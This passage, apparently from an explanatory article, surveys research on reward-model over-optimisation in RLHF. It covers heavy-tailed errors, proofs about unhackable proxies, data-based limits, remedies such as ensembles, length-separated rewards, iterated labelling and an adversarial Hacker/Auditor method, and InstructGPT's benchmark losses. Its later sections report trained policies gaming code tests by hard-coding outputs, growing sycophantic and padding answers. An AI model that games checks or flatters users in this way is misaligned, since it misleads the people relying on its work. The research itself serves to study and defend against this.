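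The formula also shows that the penalty's protection is limited. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much a response's probability has increased, so a fairly small advantage in score can make even a very rare response common. Suppose the reference policy gives a faulty response once in a million times, β is 0.02, and all other responses have the same score. The faulty response becomes as likely as all the others combined when e^(advantage/0.02) reaches one million, which requires an advantage of 0.02 × 13.8, or about 0.28. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this corresponds to a predicted 57% chance that people prefer the faulty response to one of the others. Each further 0.046 of advantage multiplies the odds of the faulty response by ten. With β = 0.1, it would need an advantage of about 1.4 to become as likely as the others combined.

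Real PPO runs stop far short of this optimum. A run that samples a few hundred thousand responses will probably never produce a one-in-a-million response, and so can't reinforce it, unless the policy first drifts towards it. The incentive is also tiny, since at a lead of 0.28 the best policy's reward after the penalty is only 0.014 higher than the reference policy's. With no penalty, the best policy always writes the top-scoring response, and Gao and colleagues' unpenalised policies were still moving away from the reference policy as training went on. The exact shortfall is hard to measure because Z depends on the score of every possible response.

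A given β may seem to protect well against over-optimisation partly because training is incomplete. A longer run or a better optimiser could get closer to π* at the same β and exploit more of the reward model's errors.

### Errors with heavy tails

The faulty response in the last example had a modest lead, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens when a few responses have enormous errors. They write the proxy reward as gold reward plus error and ask how fast the chance of an error larger than t shrinks as t grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this chance eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does for financial returns. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

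If the errors are heavy-tailed enough to make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. One way to construct such a policy is to choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all responses scoring above t to 1/t. These responses then contribute at least t × 1/t, or 1 point, to the average score. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare they were under the reference policy. The table gives the divergence, in nats, from raising the average score by between 1 and 1.5 points, for three distributions of the score under the reference policy.

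| Chance of a score above t | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| e^(−t) (exponential) | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5 | 50 | 500 |

As the threshold rises, the KL penalty for a fixed gain falls towards zero with the heavy tail but keeps growing with the normal distribution. In the heavy-tailed case, aiming for a gain of 1,000 points instead of 1 only requires a higher threshold.

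In the heavy-tailed example with t = 1,000, the policy writes a hugely overrated response once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves almost exactly like the reference policy. If the gold reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so training produces a very high score with almost no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think it more likely that the divergence and the reward would both keep growing, which could leave room for real improvement.

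Light tails give a more encouraging result. If the gold reward has no upper limit, and error and gold reward are both light-tailed and independent, the best policy's gold reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast when they keep only responses that score above a threshold and then raise the threshold. The average gold reward of the kept responses keeps rising if errors are light-tailed, but returns to its starting value if they are heavy-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the effect of over-optimising depends on the tail of the discrepancy. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

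Kwa and colleagues then examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked close to normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify, but were consistent with a light tail.

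Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, so the team also used an automated search to find high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored only 1.9 points above Llama's average, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, so Llama would almost never write it. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points, but its KL divergence from Llama would increase by about 13 nats.

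These tests measure the tail of the score, not of the error, which can't be observed without the gold reward. A light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error. The search was also limited, and the later gibberish search on a different reward model found scores 26 points above those of good answers. But high scores alone don't make a tail heavy. If such a text has a log-probability of −5,000 under the original model, writing it 1% of the time raises the average score by 0.26 points and adds about 50 nats of KL divergence.

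### Errors that depend on quality

Errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality should not cause over-optimisation, yet the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, so that responses with large positive errors tend to be bad. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the models they tested, or that a better search might have found heavy tails in the models they tested.

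In one example, the reward model's errors depend on a response's quality, but the model is right on average at every level of quality. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores responses exactly if their quality is more than one standard deviation from the average, and adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. Keeping only responses that score above 0 gives an average quality of 0.56. Raising the threshold to 1 increases the average to 0.74, but at a threshold of 2 it falls to 0.57, and at 4 to 0.32. Very high scores come mostly from mediocre responses with large positive errors, because excellent responses are rarer.

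For these distributions, average quality rises back towards 1 in the limit, rather than returning to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the mediocre responses need the smallest error in their favour to get a high reward. Their conclusion still holds, because average quality stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were independent.

In this example, the gold reward rises and then falls even though the reward model's errors have light tails, average zero at every level of quality, and follow the same rule throughout. This weakens the case for attributing the fall to unfamiliar responses. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the reward model's errors directly on familiar and unfamiliar responses of similar quality.

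### Proxies that can't be hacked

Instead of asking how bad the errors are, Skalse and colleagues ask whether a proxy can be imperfect and still unhackable, meaning that it never reverses the gold reward's order of two policies. Such a proxy may still treat two policies as equal when one is better. Their main theorem leaves very little room for such proxies. If the set of possible policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its probabilities, then an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the gold reward does or give them all the same value. (The only other exception is a gold reward that itself gives every policy the same value.)

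A reward model can rank every response correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with gold rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always writes the middle response averages 1 on both. A policy that writes the best response 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time averages 0.8 in gold reward but 1.2 in proxy reward. The proxy ranks the second policy higher because it overstates the gap between the best response and the middle one.

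The proof uses the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. For each reward function, there is therefore one direction in which small changes to these weights raise the average reward fastest. Unless the proxy and the gold reward share that direction, some small change raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other. For a language model on a fixed set of prompts, sharing the direction means that the proxy equals the gold reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant for each prompt, and no reward model trained on human comparisons will be that accurate.

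The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Text generation meets these conditions if the state is the text so far and responses have a maximum length. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies with nearly the best proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't make an imperfect proxy unhackable, because both sets contain open sets. The set of policies within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy also contains an open set if the reference policy gives every token some probability, so a KL limit can't make an imperfect proxy unhackable either.

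The result changes if there are only finitely many policies, as when a developer picks one of ten saved versions of a model. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is then an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the gold reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof used but did not state: the policies must not all lie on a single line when each is represented by how often it takes each action in each state. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so any two non-constant rewards order the policies either identically or in reverse. Even with the correction, the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and a learned reward model need not be one.

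Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the wrongly ordered policies differ by a negligible amount or training would never reach them. It also counts as hackable if it underrates an excellent policy, which is usually less worrying. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of safety, but it does not imply that any particular run will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

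*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what a developer would notice. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under a base policy, and counts a policy as hacking if it ends up with a lower true reward than that base policy. This definition is more lenient than the one for over-optimisation, because a policy just past its peak gold reward is over-optimised but still better than where it started. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, a policy would count as hacking only beyond four times the KL divergence of the peak.

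### How much optimisation a set of comparisons can support

If developers have to limit optimisation, they need to know where to stop. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a rule based on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as:

√( min( log M, K ) )

Optimising harder helps until K reaches about log M. Beyond that point the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains.

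The rule comes from a simplified model. The gold rewards of a large collection of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is suitable with probability p. The developer collects labels for M pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy picks a suitable response without regard to quality, while the trained policy may use the labels.

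The √K part of the bound follows from the result about the best policy under a KL penalty. Since the penalised objective can never exceed β log Z, any policy's average reward is at most β × KL + β log Z. Apply this to the gold reward, measured from its average:

1. The reference policy ignores quality, so the gold reward of its responses is normal with standard deviation σ. For such a distribution, log Z is σ²/(2β²).
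2. The gain in gold reward is therefore at most βK + σ²/(2β).
3. This holds for every positive β, so choose the one that makes the bound smallest, which is σ/√(2K). The bound becomes σ√(2K).

Bai and colleagues had observed that the proxy reward grew with the square root of the divergence. The proof shows that the gold reward can't grow faster than this in the theoretical model, however good the reward model is.

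The bound from the data is derived differently. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the labels give no information about any other responses. The policy can at best pick the best of those 2pM responses, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The gain is therefore at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to these limits. They use all M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals the complete ranking of those responses. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable one. For large amounts of data, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. The same pattern holds with noisy labels.

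The useful divergence grows as log(pM) under the upper bound, so ten times as many comparisons support log 10, or about 2.3, more nats. For best-of-n, this means n can also grow about tenfold. The useful divergence grows as log(p√M) under the gain that the construction achieves, so ten times the data supports only half as much, about 1.15 more nats. Both increases can be calculated without knowing p, whose value is unknown for real tasks. The gains diminish quickly. If pM rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the upper bound on the reward grows by about 15%, and the next tenfold increase adds about 12%.

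The model explains why the gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls. Its proxy is the expected gold reward given the labels, which applies the Bayesian correction from the regressional case perfectly. With this proxy, expected proxy reward and expected gold reward are equal for every policy, so optimising too hard wastes effort but does not lower the expected gold reward. The gold reward can fall only if the reward model uses its data less well than this ideal proxy does.

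To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons, covering two prompts, to all 300,000. The team then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, using best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by the formula for π*. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation.

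For each proxy size, they fitted a straight line to this peak as a function of √(log M), using ten training-set sizes. With noiseless labels, the line explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They also tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, which changed about a third of the labels. The line then explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation for the two smaller proxies. They did not report this test for the largest proxy.

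The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which explained only 57% and 80% of the variation for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. In the same case, a line in log M explained 99.0%, against 99.2% for √(log M), and log M fit very slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two are hard to distinguish because log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range it is nearly a linear function of its square root. With noiseless labels, √(log M) did fit better for the two larger proxies, by a statistically significant margin.

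The fits also describe the height of the peak, whereas the advice about K is about its position. The team found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a developer can't do. They added data by adding prompts, so the results don't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would achieve.

The team trained no policy, so the experiment can promote only responses among the 8,192 sampled for each prompt. It would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million response of the kind that can dominate the true optimum. A budget of log M is also hard to apply to PPO, which uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. For example, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy that wrote Reddit summaries people liked had moved 14 nats, but its reward model was trained on about 64,000 comparisons, for which log M is only 11. Aouad and colleagues say policy training and human preferences should be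 tested next.

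## Tests of remedies for over-optimisation

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, but Gao and colleagues found that it works much like stopping training early. Other remedies aim for a higher gold reward than early stopping can give, usually by reducing the errors in the reward that a policy can exploit. In most trials, a gold model or another language model judged the results. Among the main comparisons, only the one on response length also used human judges.

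### Combining several reward models

If several reward models make different errors, they are unlikely to overrate the same response. An ensemble scores every response with all of them and combines the scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining them:

- Mean optimisation takes the average score.
- Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score.
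- Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, so a response loses reward if the reward models disagree about it.

In this invented example, three reward models score three answers to the same question, and λ is 0.5. One reward model badly overrates the off-topic answer, and all three overrate the padded one.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
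|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.2, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Off topic | 3.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Padded | 1.9, 1.7, 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Ranking by the mean score puts the off-topic answer above the good one, while ranking by the lowest score or with a variance penalty puts it below. All three rules rank the padded answer first, because the scores don't distinguish an error shared by the reward models from real quality.

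Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, using open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models, which started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same comparisons. They differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

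The experiments first used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the final gold score for ensembles was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Optimising an ensemble's worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score produced no observed over-optimisation in this range, but optimising its mean score did when the labels were noisy.

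In PPO, which was a harder test, the two conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't prevent it without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it over 3,000 training steps, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large (β = 0.2), which lowered the gold reward. An ensemble therefore lets the developer use a much weaker KL penalty, but doesn't remove the need for one.

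An ensemble requires fine-tuning several reward models and scoring every response with each of them during training. Going from three members to four helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little in most cases.

### Why the pretraining seed matters

The gold model in these experiments also labelled the training data, so the experiments could not reveal an error that it shared with all five reward models. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human comparisons instead and looked for errors shared by every model in an ensemble.

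They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from five different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members all came from the same run.

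The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on data like their training data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining seeds chose different summaries more than half the time when each picked the best of 16.

Fine-tuning on a limited set of comparisons mostly reuses features the network learned in pretraining, so reward models with the same pretraining tend to extrapolate to unfamiliar text in the same way. In the best-of-n experiments, reward models that shared a pretraining seed with the model used for selection also overestimated the selected responses, while those with other seeds scored them markedly lower. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the two reward models in Bai and colleagues' split-data experiment also shared their pretraining data, so the gap between the models'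 scores may understate reward hacking.

Taking the lowest score also works poorly if the reward models score on different overall levels. This can happen for any prompt because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gaps between scores. If the first reward model in the example scored all three answers 4 points lower, its score would always be the lowest, and the off-topic answer would win with −0.1. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

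A larger T5 reward model judged the results. When the largest reward models selected Reddit summaries by best-of-n, the selected summary beat one from the supervised model at these rates:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining seeds | 90% |

The T5 judge had been trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so the team also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on them, as a judge. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' choices, but its judgements showed more over-optimisation in the PPO runs than the T5 judge's did. The rule for combining the ensemble's scores mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Taking the mean was usually best or close to it, and taking the lowest score did worse overall.

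In PPO training, policies still found errors that every reward model in the ensemble shared. Assistants trained for helpfulness learned to answer in lists. About 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the human data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the assistants' responses after training with the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the post, although labellers had only slightly preferred summaries that were longer and copied more. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they made fewer claims that could contradict the source.

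Pretraining five models from scratch is too expensive for most developers, so others have looked for cheaper ensembles. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with a single network that has three scoring layers. Both reached a similar gold reward, using a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. However, sharing a network should make shared errors more likely, and the gold reward may not reveal them. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found separate scoring layers less effective against reward hacking than LoRA ensembles, in which each member has its own small set of added weights throughout the network. This fits the finding that diversity among members matters.

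### A target for each part of the reward

A developer who knows roughly where the gold reward peaks can train a policy to reach that point and go no further. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2023, for rewards that combine several rule-based scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts it to a single learned reward model:

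1. Train policies with PPO and no KL penalty, and measure their gold reward along the way.
2. Find the proxy reward at which the gold reward peaks, called the proxy point.
3. Train a new policy to stay as close as possible to the reference policy while its average proxy reward reaches the proxy point.

If c is the proxy point, the last step looks for a policy that minimises

KL(π, π₀) + μ × ( c − average proxy reward )

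The multiplier μ rises while the reward is below c and falls while it is above. For any fixed μ, the objective is the usual KL-penalised one with β = 1/μ. With one reward model, the method therefore leads to a policy that some fixed β would also have produced, but it finds that β automatically. Ziegler and colleagues' controller also adjusts β during training, but to hold the KL divergence, rather than the reward, at a target.

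The method is more useful when the reward has several parts, because each part gets its own target and multiplier. Suppose a reward adds a relevance score to a length score, and extra length stops helping at 200 words. With fixed weights, the policy can keep gaining reward by adding words. Separate targets remove the incentive to add words beyond 200 but keep the incentive to be relevant.

The main drawback is that the first step requires gold measurements from a deliberately over-optimised run. A target also limits only the amount of reward, so a policy can still reach the proxy point by exploiting an error in the reward model instead of improving its answers.

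### Separating quality from length

When an exploitable feature is easy to measure, a developer can try to remove it from the reward. Singhal and colleagues had tried this for length by balancing the training comparisons, but on WebGPT the resulting reward model was hardly better than guessing. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept all the comparisons and gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length.

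During training, the sum of the two outputs has to predict the labellers' choices through the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. An additional loss is:

| correlation of quality score with length | − correlation of length score with length

This term is lowest when the length score follows length perfectly and the quality score is uncorrelated with it. If labellers preferred an answer partly because it was long, the length score can account for that part of the choice. A further term keeps the two scores from relying on the same features. The team discards the length score before reinforcement learning, so the policy trains on the quality score alone.

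The test used a 7-billion-parameter model and about 22,000 human comparisons. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The corrected reward model still favoured longer responses. When labellers had preferred the shorter of two responses, the ordinary model agreed with them 39.3% of the time and the corrected one 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing. When they had preferred the longer response, the corrected model agreed 82.4% of the time. One likely reason is that the additional loss measures correlation separately among preferred and among rejected responses. It therefore rarely compares two responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for a policy.

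Chen and colleagues compared the policies at equal length so that a judge's preference for long answers could not decide the result. The policies trained on an ordinary reward model were also given a length penalty, a cap on the reward and a wider search for good settings. GPT-4 still rated the corrected policies higher at average lengths of 210 tokens and above.

Eight college students then compared responses to 60 prompts at each of three lengths, with at least three ratings per comparison. They preferred the corrected policy at every length, and the margin grew with length. With 60 prompts, the standard error is around 6 percentage points, so the study is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

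The second output adds almost no compute to training. But a developer has to know the feature in advance and be able to measure it. Developers can measure length directly, but they would need another model to detect flattery or false confidence, and a policy could exploit that model's errors too.

### New labels in every round

New comparisons can correct errors that nobody anticipated, because they come from responses in which the policy has already begun to exploit them. Gao and colleagues derived a formula for repeated rounds of labelling but ran none. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four. Each round had three steps:

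1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picks the better one.
2. A new reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, trains on the comparisons.
3. PPO optimises a 410-million-parameter policy against this reward model for 6,000 steps.

The team repeated most settings with eight random seeds, more than is usual in such studies. In the best combination, they trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the supervised model each round. The gold reward fell below zero beyond a divergence of about 200 nats in the first round, but stayed positive even at high divergence in the fourth. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

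Continuing from the previous round's policy was much worse than a full restart. The average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was new. An over-optimised policy has lost much of the variety in its responses, so PPO has few better alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a mixture of old and new policy weights worked better, but still not as well as a full restart. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that the distances covered in successive rounds add up, which requires continuing from the latest policy. In these experiments, however, it worked better to discard the policy and keep only what the reward model had learned from the comparisons.

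Part of the gain comes from more data. The pooled set grows from 1,000 comparisons in the first round to 4,000 in the fourth, passing Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did substantially better than those from the first round, so new responses help even without a larger dataset. Training a single-round reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the supervised model's responses would show how much the new responses add.

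Retraining on all the data takes longer each round, so Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging neither their scores nor their weights clearly beat using only the latest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to matching the performance of pooling the data by the fourth round.

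The gold model supplied all the labels and final scores. If people did the labelling instead, every round would need new paid comparisons, and any bias the labellers share would recur in each batch.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

Huang and colleagues tried to keep a reward model current without collecting new labels, which is slow. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal values from which the policy computes the next token. A small added module combines these with the reward model's representation of the response.

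After each policy update, the reward model scores several responses to the same prompt. R2M treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then trains on that pair with the Bradley–Terry loss. Responses become more alike late in training, so a second loss widens the gaps between their scores. R2M updates only the added module and the scoring layer, which takes far less compute than retraining the whole reward model.

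The team tested R2M with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as the judge, from 28.4% to 34.5% after the benchmark's correction for length. On Reddit summaries, with a smaller policy, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

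The hidden states seem to account for much of the gain. The AlpacaEval win rate fell to 25.4% when Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise of the same mean and variance, and was 31.0% when they updated only the scoring layer, without hidden states. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

R2M has no outside source to correct its reward model. If the reward model overrates a flattering answer, that answer becomes the preferred one in the next training pair, and the update can strengthen the error. The rising reward during training isn't evidence of better responses, since one of the losses is designed to spread the scores apart. The win rates are better evidence, but they show that an AI judge preferred the final policies' responses, not that the gold reward would keep rising under further optimisation.

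### Searching for exploits before the policy finds them

A developer can prepare for reward hacking by training a policy to exploit the reward model deliberately and learning to recognise the results. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with two networks. The Hacker is a language model trained with PPO to score highly on a fixed reward model. The Auditor is a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal representation of a response and estimates the probability that the response is genuine. The Hacker also earns reward for responses that the Auditor accepts, so both have to keep improving.

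The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but a high score alone doesn't prove that a response is one. For each prompt, Beigi and colleagues take the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one in the reward model's internal representation. They then compute two numbers for the Hacker's response. C measures how well it lies along that direction, with 1 a perfect match. G is the amount by which it outscores the preferred response, divided by the gap between preferred and rejected. The suspicion score is:

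S = (1 − C) × G

If the rejected response scores 0, the preferred one 1 and the Hacker's 2.5, then G is 1.5. With C = 0.9, S is 0.15, and the Hacker's response may just be very good. With C = 0.2, S is 1.2, and the Hacker's response probably got its high score through something other than quality.

In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on the reward multiplied by the Auditor's probability that the response is genuine, raised to a power γ. Among responses with similarly high rewards, the Auditor assigned an average probability of 0.89 to genuine ones and 0.21 to exploits. With γ = 2, these averages would reduce a reward of 0.9 to about 0.71 for a genuine response and 0.04 for an exploit. The method requires a scale on which bad responses score near zero, since multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

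Beigi and colleagues compared the method with several other remedies. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy is the rate at which the model gave up correct answers when a user disagreed, and helpfulness was measured in the same experiment. Length is the average number of tokens in a summary. The last column gives the share of programs that, according to GPT-4, gamed the visible tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs.

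| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length | Gamed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Separate length score | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% |
| Retraining on responses that divide an ensemble | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
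| Retraining on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The older remedies all reduced exploitation but also reduced helpfulness somewhat, while the Auditor preserved nearly all the helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses gave part of the benefit, so the rest probably comes from checking each response during training. Searching for responses on which an ensemble's members disagree helped less, as one would expect if they share their worst errors.

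These figures come from the method's own developers. The table has no error bars, so it doesn't show which of the older remedies with similar results works better. The ensemble row covers only the mean, not the more conservative rules. The evaluation used task measures and judgments by GPT models.

Learning one exploit can encourage others. A Hacker trained only to game code tests also became more sycophantic, and its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. The Auditor's protection carried over less evenly to other exploits. Training it on sycophancy roughly halved the length of summaries, from 347 to 178 tokens, but reduced the rate of test gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. A developer would therefore still need to anticipate the broad kinds of exploit.

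The Auditor also learns what a genuine response looks like from responses that labellers preferred, so if labellers preferred flattering answers, it could learn to accept flattery. Beigi and colleagues reduce this risk by checking the preferred responses against measures of correctness for each task, but no such measure exists for much of what people ask an assistant.

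## Why OpenAI added pretraining data to PPO in InstructGPT

The remedies in the previous section are designed to make a higher reward indicate a better response, not to protect abilities that the training prompts rarely use, such as translating French. Ouyang and colleagues found that some such abilities declined in their early InstructGPT experiments, so they added the pretraining term to PPO to limit this.

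### What plain PPO cost

The team compared GPT-3 with its fine-tuned versions on public benchmarks. They name four on which PPO without the pretraining term did worse than GPT-3:

- SQuADv2 has questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer.
- DROP has questions that require reasoning about a passage, such as finding the second-largest age group in a list of percentages.
- HellaSwag has short descriptions of a scene, each with four possible continuations, and the model has to pick the sensible one.
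- WMT 2015 has French sentences to translate into English.

The table gives the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, all out of 100. SQuADv2 and DROP are scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. Translation is scored by BLEU, which compares word sequences with a reference translation, and HellaSwag by the percentage of correct choices. Few-shot prompts contain worked examples, unlike zero-shot prompts.

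| Task | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
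| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Plain PPO scored below GPT-3 in every row. With few-shot prompts, the largest model lost about 18 points on SQuADv2, 13 on translation, 7 on DROP and 3 on HellaSwag. The smaller models lost less on all four. On SQuADv2, they lost 11 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 10 at 6 billion. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI tried fewer learning rates with the largest model.

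Some scores rose under plain PPO. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from a passage, the model scored 71% with worked examples, compared with 61% for GPT-3, although the test has only 277 questions.

Part of the measured loss may come from how the model words its answers. The correct answer to the DROP question about age groups is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is right, but only three of its twelve words match, so its F1 is 40 out of 100 if every word counts. Training on the kind of responses labellers like could encourage full sentences like this.

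The supervised model's DROP scores fit this explanation. It scored 15.8 without worked examples, far below GPT-3, but 35.9 with them, slightly above GPT-3. It could evidently still do the task once the prompt showed what kind of answer to give, so scores with worked examples are probably a better guide to lost ability. By that measure, plain PPO did lose some ability, since it scored only 27.8 on DROP with worked examples.

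The difference between the supervised and PPO columns does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the PPO models started from a different supervised model. The supervised model in the table was trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, while the PPO models started from one trained for two epochs with some pretraining data mixed in. Plain PPO also started from this model, so a little pretraining data before reinforcement learning did not prevent the losses in performance.

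### Why the losses mattered to OpenAI

OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models in January 2022 in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, and warned that developers are less likely to adopt an alignment technique if it makes models worse at tasks people care about. Ouyang and colleagues have the same worry about future, highly capable systems.

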